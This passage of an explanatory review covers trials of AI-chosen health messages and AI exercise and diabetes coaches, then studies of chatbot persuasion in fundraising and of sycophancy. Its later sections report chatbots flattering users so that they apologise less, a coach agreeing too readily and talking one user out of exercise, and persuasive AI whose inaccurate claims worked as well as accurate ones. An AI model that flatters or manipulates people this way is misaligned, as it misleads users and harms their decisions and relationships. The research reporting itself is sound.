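The researchers had specified four primary comparisons for the second month: random messages against no messages, the algorithm against random messages, the survey rule against random messages, and the algorithm against the survey rule. None was statistically significant, with or without adjustment for multiple comparisons. The 210-step lead over the controls was significant but was not one of the four. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 200 steps, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 147. The algorithm probably helped a little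 in the first month and may have continued to help in the second, but the trial did not establish that the benefit continued.

Messages chosen without learning had almost no effect. In the second month, people who received random messages gained 63 steps more than the controls, and those who received survey-based messages gained 75 more, both well within the range of chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that a one-time survey cannot track obstacles that change from day to day. The survey rule may also have been a poor one. It sent people messages about their weak points, so anyone who gave themselves the top score for ability never got a message about ability. Yet the algorithm came to favour ability messages, and users liked them best. The survey rule also sent more messages about physical surroundings than the other methods did, and users liked these least, partly because they relied on pavements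 or stairs that weren't there.

The algorithm's choices were less personal than "personalised" suggests. Its model relied most on users' step patterns before the trial, their weight and their age, none of which changed during the study. The previous day's steps mattered less, and users' ratings of messages were not among the important factors. Compared with random selection, the algorithm sent about 10% more ability messages and 7% more messages in the afternoon. A company could now reproduce much of that with a fixed rule based on these results. PEARL had only two delivery times a day, so it was also a weak test of sending prompts at the right moment.

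### Who was left out, and some figures that disagree

More than two-fifths of the 13,463 people assigned to a group do not appear in the results. Of those missing, 1,522 withdrew, 1,511 wore the tracker too little, and most of the remaining 2,700 or so presumably turned out to walk more than the limit of 8,000 steps a day. Excluding people for what they did before the trial is harmless, but excluding those who quit or stopped wearing the device can distort the comparison, because the messages may have affected who stayed. The analysis included 55% of the controls and 59% of the algorithm's group. If the controls who left were the least keen, the remaining controls would be unusually active and the algorithm's benefit would look too small, but the bias could also run the other way.

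Women made up 86% of those analysed, the average age was 42, and everyone already owned a Fitbit. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which has not released the data.

Several published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the share analysed as 68.0%, but 7,711 is 57.3% of 13,463. The group averages in the table above imply leads over the controls of 286 and 201 steps, about ten fewer each month than the regression results. An earlier version, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), put average baselines at about 7,200 steps in one place and 5,600 in another. The spread reported with the higher figure is impossible in a group where everyone averages under 8,000, and the final paper uses the lower figure throughout. These inconsistencies don't change the main result, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on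 the exact numbers. The team registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only afterwards, although the earlier version mentions a prior public registration elsewhere.

### Earlier trials in patients

Two smaller trials reported larger effects. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) describes DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the analysis covers 168 participants rather than the planned 276. One group got daily texts chosen by an algorithm, such as "Yesterday, you walked 3824 steps". A second group got texts chosen at random, and a third got only a weekly question about mood. Estimated daily steps rose by 19% with the algorithm, 1.6% with random texts and 3.9% with only the mood question.

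The 19% gain is less impressive given where the two groups started. The algorithm's group gained 606 steps from an estimated start of 3,197, while the random group gained 59 from 3,698. They finished almost level, at about 3,800 and 3,760, and a group that starts low by chance will tend to catch up. The algorithm also skipped messages less often than random selection did, so its users got about 1.8 texts a day compared with 1.6. Texting people more often might have had some of the same effect by itself.

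The REINFORCE trial applied the idea to diabetes medicines, using electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, randomly assigned 60 patients to personalised daily texts or no texts for six months. Average adherence was 74.3% with texts and 67.7% without, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Statistical adjustment raised the estimated gap to 13.6 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 27.1. The small sample and the size of the adjustment are reasons for caution.

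The algorithm in REINFORCE was rewarded when patients took their medicine, which is unusually close to what their doctors wanted. But the control group received no texts, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the algorithm's learning from the benefit of a daily reminder. In an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients who received texts responded about equally well to every type. If that is typical, personalising the texts would make little difference for about half of users.

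### Letting a language model write the message

A bandit algorithm that chooses from a fixed set of messages can pick the right theme but still send a message unrelated to the user's day. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tried to solve this by having a bandit choose the type of message and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, write it. The types were self-monitoring, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, and comparison with other people. Participants first wrote a few lines about their day, which the language model could use. The system sends only one message a day and is much simpler than a coach that holds a conversation.

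For 28 days the researchers randomly varied how each participant's message was produced, and 54 people rated 941 messages from 1 to 5. Stock messages averaged 2.62 when chosen at random and 2.76 when the bandit chose them. Messages written by the language model averaged 3.79, whether the bandit or the language model chose the type of message. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the writing, though part of it may have been due to length, since the stock messages were much shorter.

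The reward signal was the rating, and the study did not measure steps. People can like a message without acting on it, and such opinions can mean little. In PEARL's exit survey, 49% of the controls who answered said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, though they had never received any. Song and colleagues did ask about motivation to exercise before and after the month. They found no clear change, but they could match the answers of only 28 people, and the final survey fell in the exam period.

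### Why messages wear off

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. People learn nothing new from the tenth suggestion to take the stairs, and may stop reading it. Frequent messages can also annoy users, who may then mute the app and miss later prompts that could have helped them.

Early evidence of this came from HeartSteps, an activity app developed by university researchers. Liao and colleagues describe a six-week study of its first version with 37 inactive adults, in which the app chose at random five times a day whether to send a suggestion. This is called a micro-randomised trial because it randomises what happens at each moment instead of assigning people to groups. The researchers could compare steps in the half hour after a suggestion with steps in half hours without one. Suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. People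 who had recently received many suggestions also responded less to the next one and were less active later.

An algorithm that counts only the next half hour's activity will leave out that later effect and send too many messages. The second version of HeartSteps therefore kept a running score of recent prompts, called the dosage. At each of the five daily decision times, the app multiplied the old score by 0.95 and added 1 if it had sent anything since the previous decision time. For someone who gets a prompt every time, the score climbs towards 20, and after the prompts stop it takes nearly three days to fall by half. The app estimated how much a high score would reduce future activity, and became less likely to send a suggestion when this reduction was large compared with the expected benefit.

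PEARL's algorithm, by contrast, could never learn that a day without a message would be better, because all 12 of its actions were messages. Lee and colleagues interpret the fall in its lead over the controls, from 296 steps to 210, as a sign that the effect was fading. In their day-by-day analysis, the lead shrank by an estimated 0.6 steps a day, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 3.4 steps a day to a gain of 2.2, so the lead may not have shrunk at all. The large stock of messages may have slowed habituation, or two months may have been too short to measure it.

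### Why next-day steps cannot show a habit

A standard contextual bandit ignores how each message affects later days. This makes learning faster, but it favours messages with quick results. For example, a reminder might raise steps by 6% on the day and have no lasting effect, while a planning message raises them by only 4% on the day but leaves the user walking 1% more on every later day. After ten planning messages, the lasting gain alone would be 10%. The bandit would still favour the reminder, because it attributes each day's extra steps to that day's message or to the user's general level of activity.

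Even a steady rise in the signal would not show that people had formed a habit. Someone who now walks automatically after lunch can have the same step count as someone who walks only because the phone buzzes. To tell them apart, researchers have to stop the messages and keep counting steps, or measure how automatic the walking has become. PEARL did neither, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their signal did not reward the algorithm for producing lasting change. They recommend using one that does.

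Measuring habit directly is possible but slow. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to take a brisk 15-minute walk after a chosen cue and to rate every day for 105 days how automatic it felt. Habits developed very differently from person to person, which makes it hard for an algorithm to learn from one user what will build a habit in another.

A trial called ADAPT will use a slower signal, a weekly survey of how people feel about being active. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to follow 75 people for 36 weeks with an algorithm designed to improve those feelings. The team chose this target because people who feel better about exercise tend to do more of it later. The algorithm decides twice a day, six days a week, whether to send a suggestion, so 12 decisions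 share one survey score. To estimate how much each decision contributed, it uses earlier measures, such as steps over the next four hours and how people expect activity to feel. It also tracks whether users still open the app, wear the tracker and answer surveys, since a drop may mean that the messages have become a burden. The design aims much more directly than PEARL's did at making exercise rewarding, but so far the team has tested it only in simulations.

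YourMove, a 12-month trial with 386 inactive adults, could provide more evidence on lasting change. *Optimizing and Testing an Individualized and Adaptive Physical Activity Digital Health Intervention*, by Kim, Mansour-Assi and colleagues, describes a system that first varies a person's step goals and points to learn how they respond. It then adjusts both each day to move them towards a target and help them form a walking habit. The comparison group also gets a tracker, texts and up to $50 in rewards, but has a fixed goal of 10,000 steps, so the trial tests the effect of personalisation. Its main outcome is weekly minutes of moderate or vigorous activity after a year. The team expected results in early 2026. A February 2026 copy of the trial's registry entry (Syfrah, 2022) gives 8 November 2025 as the completion date but lists no results, and none appear to have come out by early December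 2026.

TRY AIM, a trial with 360 adults aged 18 to 29, also tests what people do once the messages stop, which is not the main purpose of ADAPT or YourMove. It compares tailored messages with random ones and with none for a year, then measures steps again six months later, according to Tundra Space's *Testing Responses of Young Adults to Intervention Messages (TRY AIM)*. The trial is due to finish in September 2027.

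## Do AI coaches change what people do?

A coach works with someone for weeks or months, helps them choose goals, and changes the plan when it fails, whereas a message suggesting a walk takes a few seconds to read and needs no reply. Researchers have compared AI coaches both with human coaches and with simpler apps.

### What a coach adds to a prompt

Coaching usually starts with a goal, such as 150 minutes of exercise a week, and a plan for when, where and how to do it. "Walk more" becomes "walk to the river and back at 12:30 on Tuesday". The coach can then remind users of what they have already decided to do. If they miss the walk, it can ask what got in the way and help them reschedule.

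Many coaches also use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick originally developed for people with drinking problems. It is based on the idea that most people who might change have mixed feelings about it. If a counsellor argues for the change, the client tends to argue against it. The counsellor therefore asks open questions, restates the answers, and tries to get the client to give their own reasons for changing.

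Suppose someone says they ought to exercise but are exhausted after work. A directive coach might tell them to try mornings. A motivational interviewer might remark that exercise seems to matter to them even when they are tired, and ask why. The person might answer that they want to keep up with their grandchildren. In the example of the Monday-morning run, this conversation may lead the person to give more weight to the 10 units of later benefit, or help them find an activity that takes less than 6 units of effort, without adding any outside reward.

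A language model needs detailed instructions to work this way. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app with a chatbot coach called Beebo. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), the team first simply asked a model to interview new users, but it wandered off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about what people wanted. The final design builds on GPTCoach, the team's earlier chatbot, which conducted only this opening interview. One set of instructions makes the model cover each topic in an established Stanford coaching programme before moving to the next. For each reply, one AI agent picks one of 11 strategies, such as asking an open question, and a second agent writes the text.

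Memory and sensor data help a coach fit its advice to the person. A fitness tracker can record that someone walked less this week, but only the user can explain that they hurt their foot or changed shifts. Beebo uses such details in later plans and notifications. By contrast, PEARL's algorithm had little information about its users' lives beyond a one-time survey.

### What commercial coaches offer

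Companies call quite different products "AI coaches". *Discovering Engagement Personas in a Digital Diabetes Prevention Program* describes Lark, an American service in which members follow lessons and chat with software that remembers their past exchanges. Human experts designed the conversations. Sweetch relies mainly on tracking and timed notifications. January AI combines an app with a wearable glucose sensor. WHOOP, which sells a fitness wristband, added a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Google began testing a coach based on its Gemini models with Fitbit subscribers in October 2025.

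In a study that Jörke and colleagues cite, WHOOP users complained most often that the chatbot's replies were generic and too focused on performance. Jörke told Stanford HAI that commercial apps often treat coaching as an optimisation problem, in which the software collects data and prescribes a workout, and the user is expected to do it.

There is little good evidence on whether these products work. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to August 2026 and found 11, ten of them about commercial products. Only one was a randomised trial. Most of the others compared the same people before and after using the product, often leaving out those who had stopped using it. In one study of Lark, by the company's employees, members lost an average of 4.1% of their weight in a year, but this figure covers only the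 414 of 3,933 who supplied a weight at 12 months.

Ekwunife and colleagues ran a study in rural India with a comparison group, but did not assign people to it at random. For six months, 1,048 adults got two WhatsApp messages a week, either personalised by AI or the same for everyone. They report no difference between the groups in body mass index or in the odds of exercising for 30 minutes a day.

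### A year with an app or a human coach

The one randomised trial compared Sweetch with the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American diet and exercise course for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. In the course's original trial, people who took it with human coaches were 58% less likely to develop diabetes, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). Yet *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, by Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), notes that fewer than 1% of eligible adults take part in such a programme.

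Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, enrolled 368 adults (median age 58) with prediabetes who were overweight or obese. They randomly referred half to Sweetch, an AI-powered programme that sent participants a digital scale and had no human coaches. They referred the rest to remote group programmes with human coaches, which met weekly for 16 sessions and then less often. After the referral, the researchers did nothing to keep people involved in either programme.

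To meet the composite main outcome, people had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, all year. They also had to lose at least 5% of their weight, or lose at least 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

| Share of each group | Sweetch | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
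| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the composite outcome | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by 0.2 points (if in the prediabetic range at the start) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

A small trial can miss a large difference between two treatments, so finding no significant difference does not show that they are equally good. A noninferiority trial sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new treatment may be, then tests whether the data rule out a larger shortfall. Here the limit was 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the coaches', and the confidence interval ruled out a shortfall of more than 8.2 points, so the app met the criterion for noninferiority.

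The limit was generous. About 32% of people succeeded with human coaches, so it would have allowed an app with a true success rate of 17%. The result was better than that, but it could still mean that the app helps about a quarter fewer people than the coaches.

### What the comparison with coaches leaves open

A larger problem is that the trial had no comparison group without a programme. If human coaching did little for these people, an app could match it by doing little too. Some people lose weight in any given year, and ordinary variation can produce a 0.2-point fall in HbA1c. At most 31 of the 58 people who succeeded with Sweetch lost 5% of their weight, so at least 27 must have qualified in one of the other ways. In *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, a 2026 talk, Mathioudakis argued that the coached group's results resembled those of ordinary community programmes. This suggests that the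 coaches were not unusually bad, but it doesn't show how many people would have succeeded without a programme.

The exercise figures show no sign of improvement. Lalani and colleagues analysed 151 people from the Sweetch group and found a median of 250 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week at the start, already far above the 150-minute target. Ekwunife and colleagues report 210 minutes for the group at 12 months, compared with 174 for people with human coaches. The two Sweetch figures cover somewhat different people and may not be exactly comparable, but there should have been a rise if the app had made its users much more active.

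The trial also provides little evidence about current chatbots, because it ran from 2021 to 2024 and Sweetch used no language model. Sweetch worked more like PEARL. According to Mathioudakis, an algorithm used the phone's location, calendar and movement data to send notifications, and learned which content and timing drew engagement. The reward signal therefore seems to have been closer to app use than to weight or blood sugar. In his talk, Mathioudakis listed a version with a language model among future directions.

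Even these notifications may not have helped much. Lalani and colleagues surveyed 128 people after a year, and 29% agreed that the notifications had helped them reach their goals, while 30% disagreed. Half credited the digital scale, and nearly half the tracking of weight and activity. The most common answer about the app's challenges, competitions and leaderboard was neutral. A cheaper product with a scale, a step counter and some graphs might have worked as well.

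People who used Sweetch more had better results, but the app may not have been the cause. Those who opened it on more than 175 of the first 330 days had 2.6 times the odds of meeting the composite outcome compared with those who opened it on 49 or fewer. Motivated people may both use an app more and lose more weight, and people who are losing weight may open the app more often because they enjoy seeing their progress. The comparison between the randomised groups is more reliable, and in it the group with the higher completion rate did not have better results.

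Lalani's team also analysed how people felt about the two programmes. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that human coaching scored higher on every part of a 30-item scale of acceptability, with the widest gap for overall satisfaction. Of the people assigned to Sweetch, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of those with human coaches would have preferred the app. More people started and finished with Sweetch, probably because it was more convenient. They began after a median of 11 days, compared with 26 for human coaching. But the live groups offered company and Sweetch did not hold conversations, so people might be more satisfied with a chatbot than they were with Sweetch.

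### Does conversation add anything?

Jörke and colleagues tested this with Bloom. For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the language model. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders, activity charts and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as users completed their plans. In the version without the language model, people typed answers to the same questions about their goals, but the app did nothing with the answers. Each participant's Apple Watch recorded their activity before and during the study.

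People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app and planned more varied exercise, with 3.8 kinds of activity a week compared with 2.5, but they were no more active. Across both groups, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months, and the share getting 150 minutes of exercise a week rose from 36% to 72%. The estimated gain in daily steps was 692 smaller with Beebo, and activity seemed to fall off more slowly, but both differences could be due to chance.

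The doubling itself is weak evidence for either version of the app. The study took place in May and June, so the months before it were colder. Participants also had long interviews, weekly surveys and a call from the researchers, and received at least $126. In PEARL, people who got no study messages also walked more after joining.

Beebo seems to have had more effect on attitudes. On a five-point scale, people's belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 without. Satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points with Beebo and 1.0 without. Enjoyment of exercise rose by 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively, and confidence in their ability to exercise did not change in either group. The researchers ran no significance tests on these answers because, with so many questions, some results could have appeared significant by chance. Some of these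 differences may therefore be noise.

Jörke and colleagues suggest that better attitudes could help people stay active for longer. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to test it, and better attitudes could also make people less active. One participant learned from Beebo that digging holes in the garden counts as exercise. This might encourage someone who felt hopeless about getting fit, or it might persuade them that they already do enough. Feeling better about an unchanged routine can improve their wellbeing, but it won't make them fitter.

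In interviews, people mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them going, and described the chat as a support. They liked being able to swap a walk for a bike ride by asking. Some wanted more pressure. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed, and another that it talked them out of exercising by offering to make the plan easier. Motivational interviewing is meant to leave decisions to the client, and a language model that tends to agree with users may take this too far.

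James Landay, one of the study's senior researchers, told Stanford HAI that the version without Beebo was deliberately hard to beat because it had features that few commercial apps offer. This is a fair point, and 54 people are too few to detect a modest benefit. Still, the study provides no evidence that adding a chatbot to a good exercise app would get people moving more.

### Following a chatbot's advice

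Many people use a general chatbot as a kind of coach, asking it what to do about their sleep, job or marriage. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 2,302 adults, chosen to be representative of the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model received personal details about the user. A comparison group talked to the same model about hobbies.

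Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so. But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had. Some had no doubt tried a suggested recipe or book, but the figure also suggests that people say yes to this question easily. The study had no independent check on what anyone did. It also can't show how many would have taken the same step without advice, since someone who spends 20 minutes thinking about a bad back may well book an appointment anyway.

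Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The model had only survey answers and basic facts about each person, so a chatbot with months of past conversations might have more influence. But few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly, according to an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots.

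Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires about mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar topics. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. The gap had closed by the follow-up, and any benefit from the advice was very small at most, given the margin of error. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change, or may already be feeling better.

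Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that personal advice did no more for wellbeing than a chat about hobbies. The paper's full title makes the broader claim that following the advice "does not improve" wellbeing. Two or three weeks may also be too soon to see the benefit of a new job or a mended friendship. One conversation is a poor test of coaching, since the chatbot never asked how things had gone or helped anyone adjust a plan.

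### Rewards, enjoyment and habit

These studies give little evidence on whether a coach can make good behaviour more rewarding. Sweetch combined all four routes: badges and leaderboards as outside rewards, weight graphs that made a delayed benefit visible sooner, goals that rose gradually to keep exercise manageable, and timed prompts. The trial compared the whole package with human coaching, so it cannot show which parts worked. The Bloom study isolated the effect of the conversation, which could help by making later benefits more vivid or exercise easier to fit into a week. GPT-4o's advice added no reward beyond any that came from the suggested action.

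Older chatbots seldom used rewards either. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies. Only nine of the chatbots used techniques the reviewers classed as reward or threat, while 31 gave feedback or monitored behaviour and 24 helped with goals and plans. One trial compared a chatbot that offered a full set of rewards with a version that left out those meant to make the activity satisfying in itself. Activity increased more with the full set, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

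The review's overall results look better than they are. Of the 43 studies, 33 measured health behaviour or related outcomes such as stress and weight, with 120 comparisons in total. People improved in 98 of these, but the reviewers counted any improvement, however small or uncertain. Only 43 comparisons, about 36%, showed an effect larger than 0.5 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. Only 14 of the 43 studies were randomised trials, and many of the rest had no comparison group. The search ended in March 2024, and most of the chatbots ran on older tools such as IBM Watson, so the review provides little evidence about coaches based on current language models.

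Of the trials above, only Bloom measured self-reported enjoyment, which rose by almost the same amount with and without the coach. The diabetes trial measured weight and blood sugar but did not follow people long enough to see who developed diabetes. None of the three measured how automatic the new behaviour became or whether it continued after the coaching ended.

Fu and colleagues found only five studies that followed people after a chatbot programme ended. Two randomised trials found no consistent reduction in stress up to 12 weeks later. In a programme for people with eating disorder symptoms, the advantage over the comparison group fell from 0.41 standard deviations at 12 weeks to 0.20 at 24 weeks. The best long-term result came from a smoking programme whose users were still doing well after a year, but they had also been seeing a doctor.

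## Can conversation with an AI make people more generous and cooperative?

A coach for exercise or diet helps the person who uses it, but giving to charity or making up after a quarrel also depends on how much that person cares about somebody else. Three experiments published in 2026 tested whether talking to a chatbot can change this kind of behaviour, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a chatbot raised much more for charity than professional fundraisers did. In another, people who discussed a donation with a chatbot gave no more than people who hadn't discussed it at all. In the third, flattering chatbots made people less willing to apologise.

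### An AI fundraiser

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and did not tell them whether their partner was human. After about ten minutes, people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

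The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised giving by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence a person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more.

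The researchers did not test the AI with any other strategy, so the facts about impact may not be why it worked. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the survey, including several it had not been instructed to use, so they may just have been reporting that it had convinced them. Canvassers usually work in person, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. The amount of text may also have mattered. In the team's experiments on political opinions, the AI averaged 294 words a message and elite debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which matters for whether such persuasion is legitimate.

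About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 points, with a margin of error from −2.2 to 5.0. The fading matters little to a fundraiser, because the charity keeps the money from the first round, but it matters more to anyone hoping that such conversations will make people more generous in general.

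### An AI adviser

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI with more neutral instructions. Each of the 423 participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The AI's instructions described the lottery and asked it to stay on topic, but didn't tell it to encourage giving.

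People who talked to the AI gave £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 for those with a human adviser and £30.4 for those with none. These differences could easily be due to chance. Although the experiment was fairly small, its results make a big increase unlikely. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less with the AI than with no advice to about £1 more. The top of that range is about one percentage point of the prize, far below the 21-point increase in the fundraising experiment.

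The AI lacked influence even though people rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by at least 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. It wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and more often gave facts about the charity. But it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9.

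### Flattery and apologies

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied its effect on quarrels in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a critical chatbot.

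Flattery made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, try to improve matters or change their behaviour. Compared with criticism, it lowered this willingness by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes, and by 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the real ones. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after flattery and 75% did so after criticism. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to repair the real quarrels.

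No group went without advice or received a neutral reply, so some of the gap may have come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. That would be evidence that an AI can encourage prosocial behaviour. (The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.) No one judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have been right.

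People still rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Being told that no apology is needed brings immediate relief, so flattery can make the chatbot more rewarding to consult and an apology less likely.

### Do chatbots flatter more than people do?

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When people asked for ordinary advice, human replies endorsed their actions 39% of the time, and the models endorsed them much more often.

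Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. A friend or a stranger in a private chat might be gentler, which would make the models look less unusual. Cheng's team acknowledges that Reddit has its own norms but reports similar results using the judgments of paid online workers. The objection also does not apply to the team's three experiments, which compared flattering replies with critical ones and needed no human baseline.

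The donation experiment provides a fairer comparison, since the human and AI advisers had the same task and similar instructions. Maier's team classified the conversations with a lightly adapted version of Cheng's method. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. The AI openly challenged the plan in 0% of conversations and the human advisers in 3%. The AI was clearly more agreeable, but affirming a plan is not always sycophantic, as there is nothing wrong with planning to give away £20 of a £97 prize. The measure also counted advice that merely built on what the person intended.

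### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and then to imitate example answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores the chatbot's answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score higher. This training rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

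*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose that before RLHF a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of its answers and corrects it in 60%, so the odds of agreement are 2 to 3. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, each unit of training pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 3/2. One unit raises the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 50%, two units raise it to 60%, and four raise it to 77%. If raters prefer corrections, the same process reduces agreement. If the model almost never agrees with the falsehood to begin with, the same pressure adds few agreeing answers.

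Raters seem to favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of comparisons that Anthropic had collected, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues, public accounts of such problems have blamed training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of approval. Feeds that rank posts by clicks have a similar weakness.

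But approval may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three small open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In a test of flattering personal advice, one model's score rose from 41% to 77% as it learned from examples, then fell to 74% after preference training.

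Much of the flattery may therefore come from the examples that developers choose. However, Yang and colleagues tested models trained on fixed sets of comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about a company that trains on ratings from millions of users. The examples and training on approval probably both contribute. Removing approval from the training signal might make a chatbot less flattering, but it would not be enough if the example answers were already too agreeable.

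### Why the three results differ

The AI's instructions are the most likely explanation. Claude was told to raise money, while ChatGPT was told only to discuss a decision, and it mostly supported what people already intended. That support makes little difference to someone with a reasonable plan for a donation, but it can do harm when someone has behaved badly and would rather not apologise. If this explanation is right, a general chatbot will not make people kinder by default, even if the same model could persuade them to give more when instructed to raise money.

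No one has tested this directly by changing the instructions while keeping the charity, the model and the sum the same. The size of the stake also differed. Giving away 21 pence of an unexpected £1 is easier than giving away £21 of a £97 prize, and Hackenburg's team warns that its result may not hold for large or regular donations. But people in the other experiment would give up the money only if they won. Each had a 1 in 423 chance, so the prize was worth only about 23 pence per person on average, though they may still have thought of the decision as one involving £97.

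The people in the lottery experiment also knew they were talking to an AI, but this probably mattered less. In Cheng's second experiment, the same replies had much the same effect on people's willingness to apologise whether the researchers attributed them to a human or an AI, although people trusted the supposed human more. People in the lottery experiment had also named an amount before the conversation, which may have made them less likely to change it.

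### Bots in cooperation games

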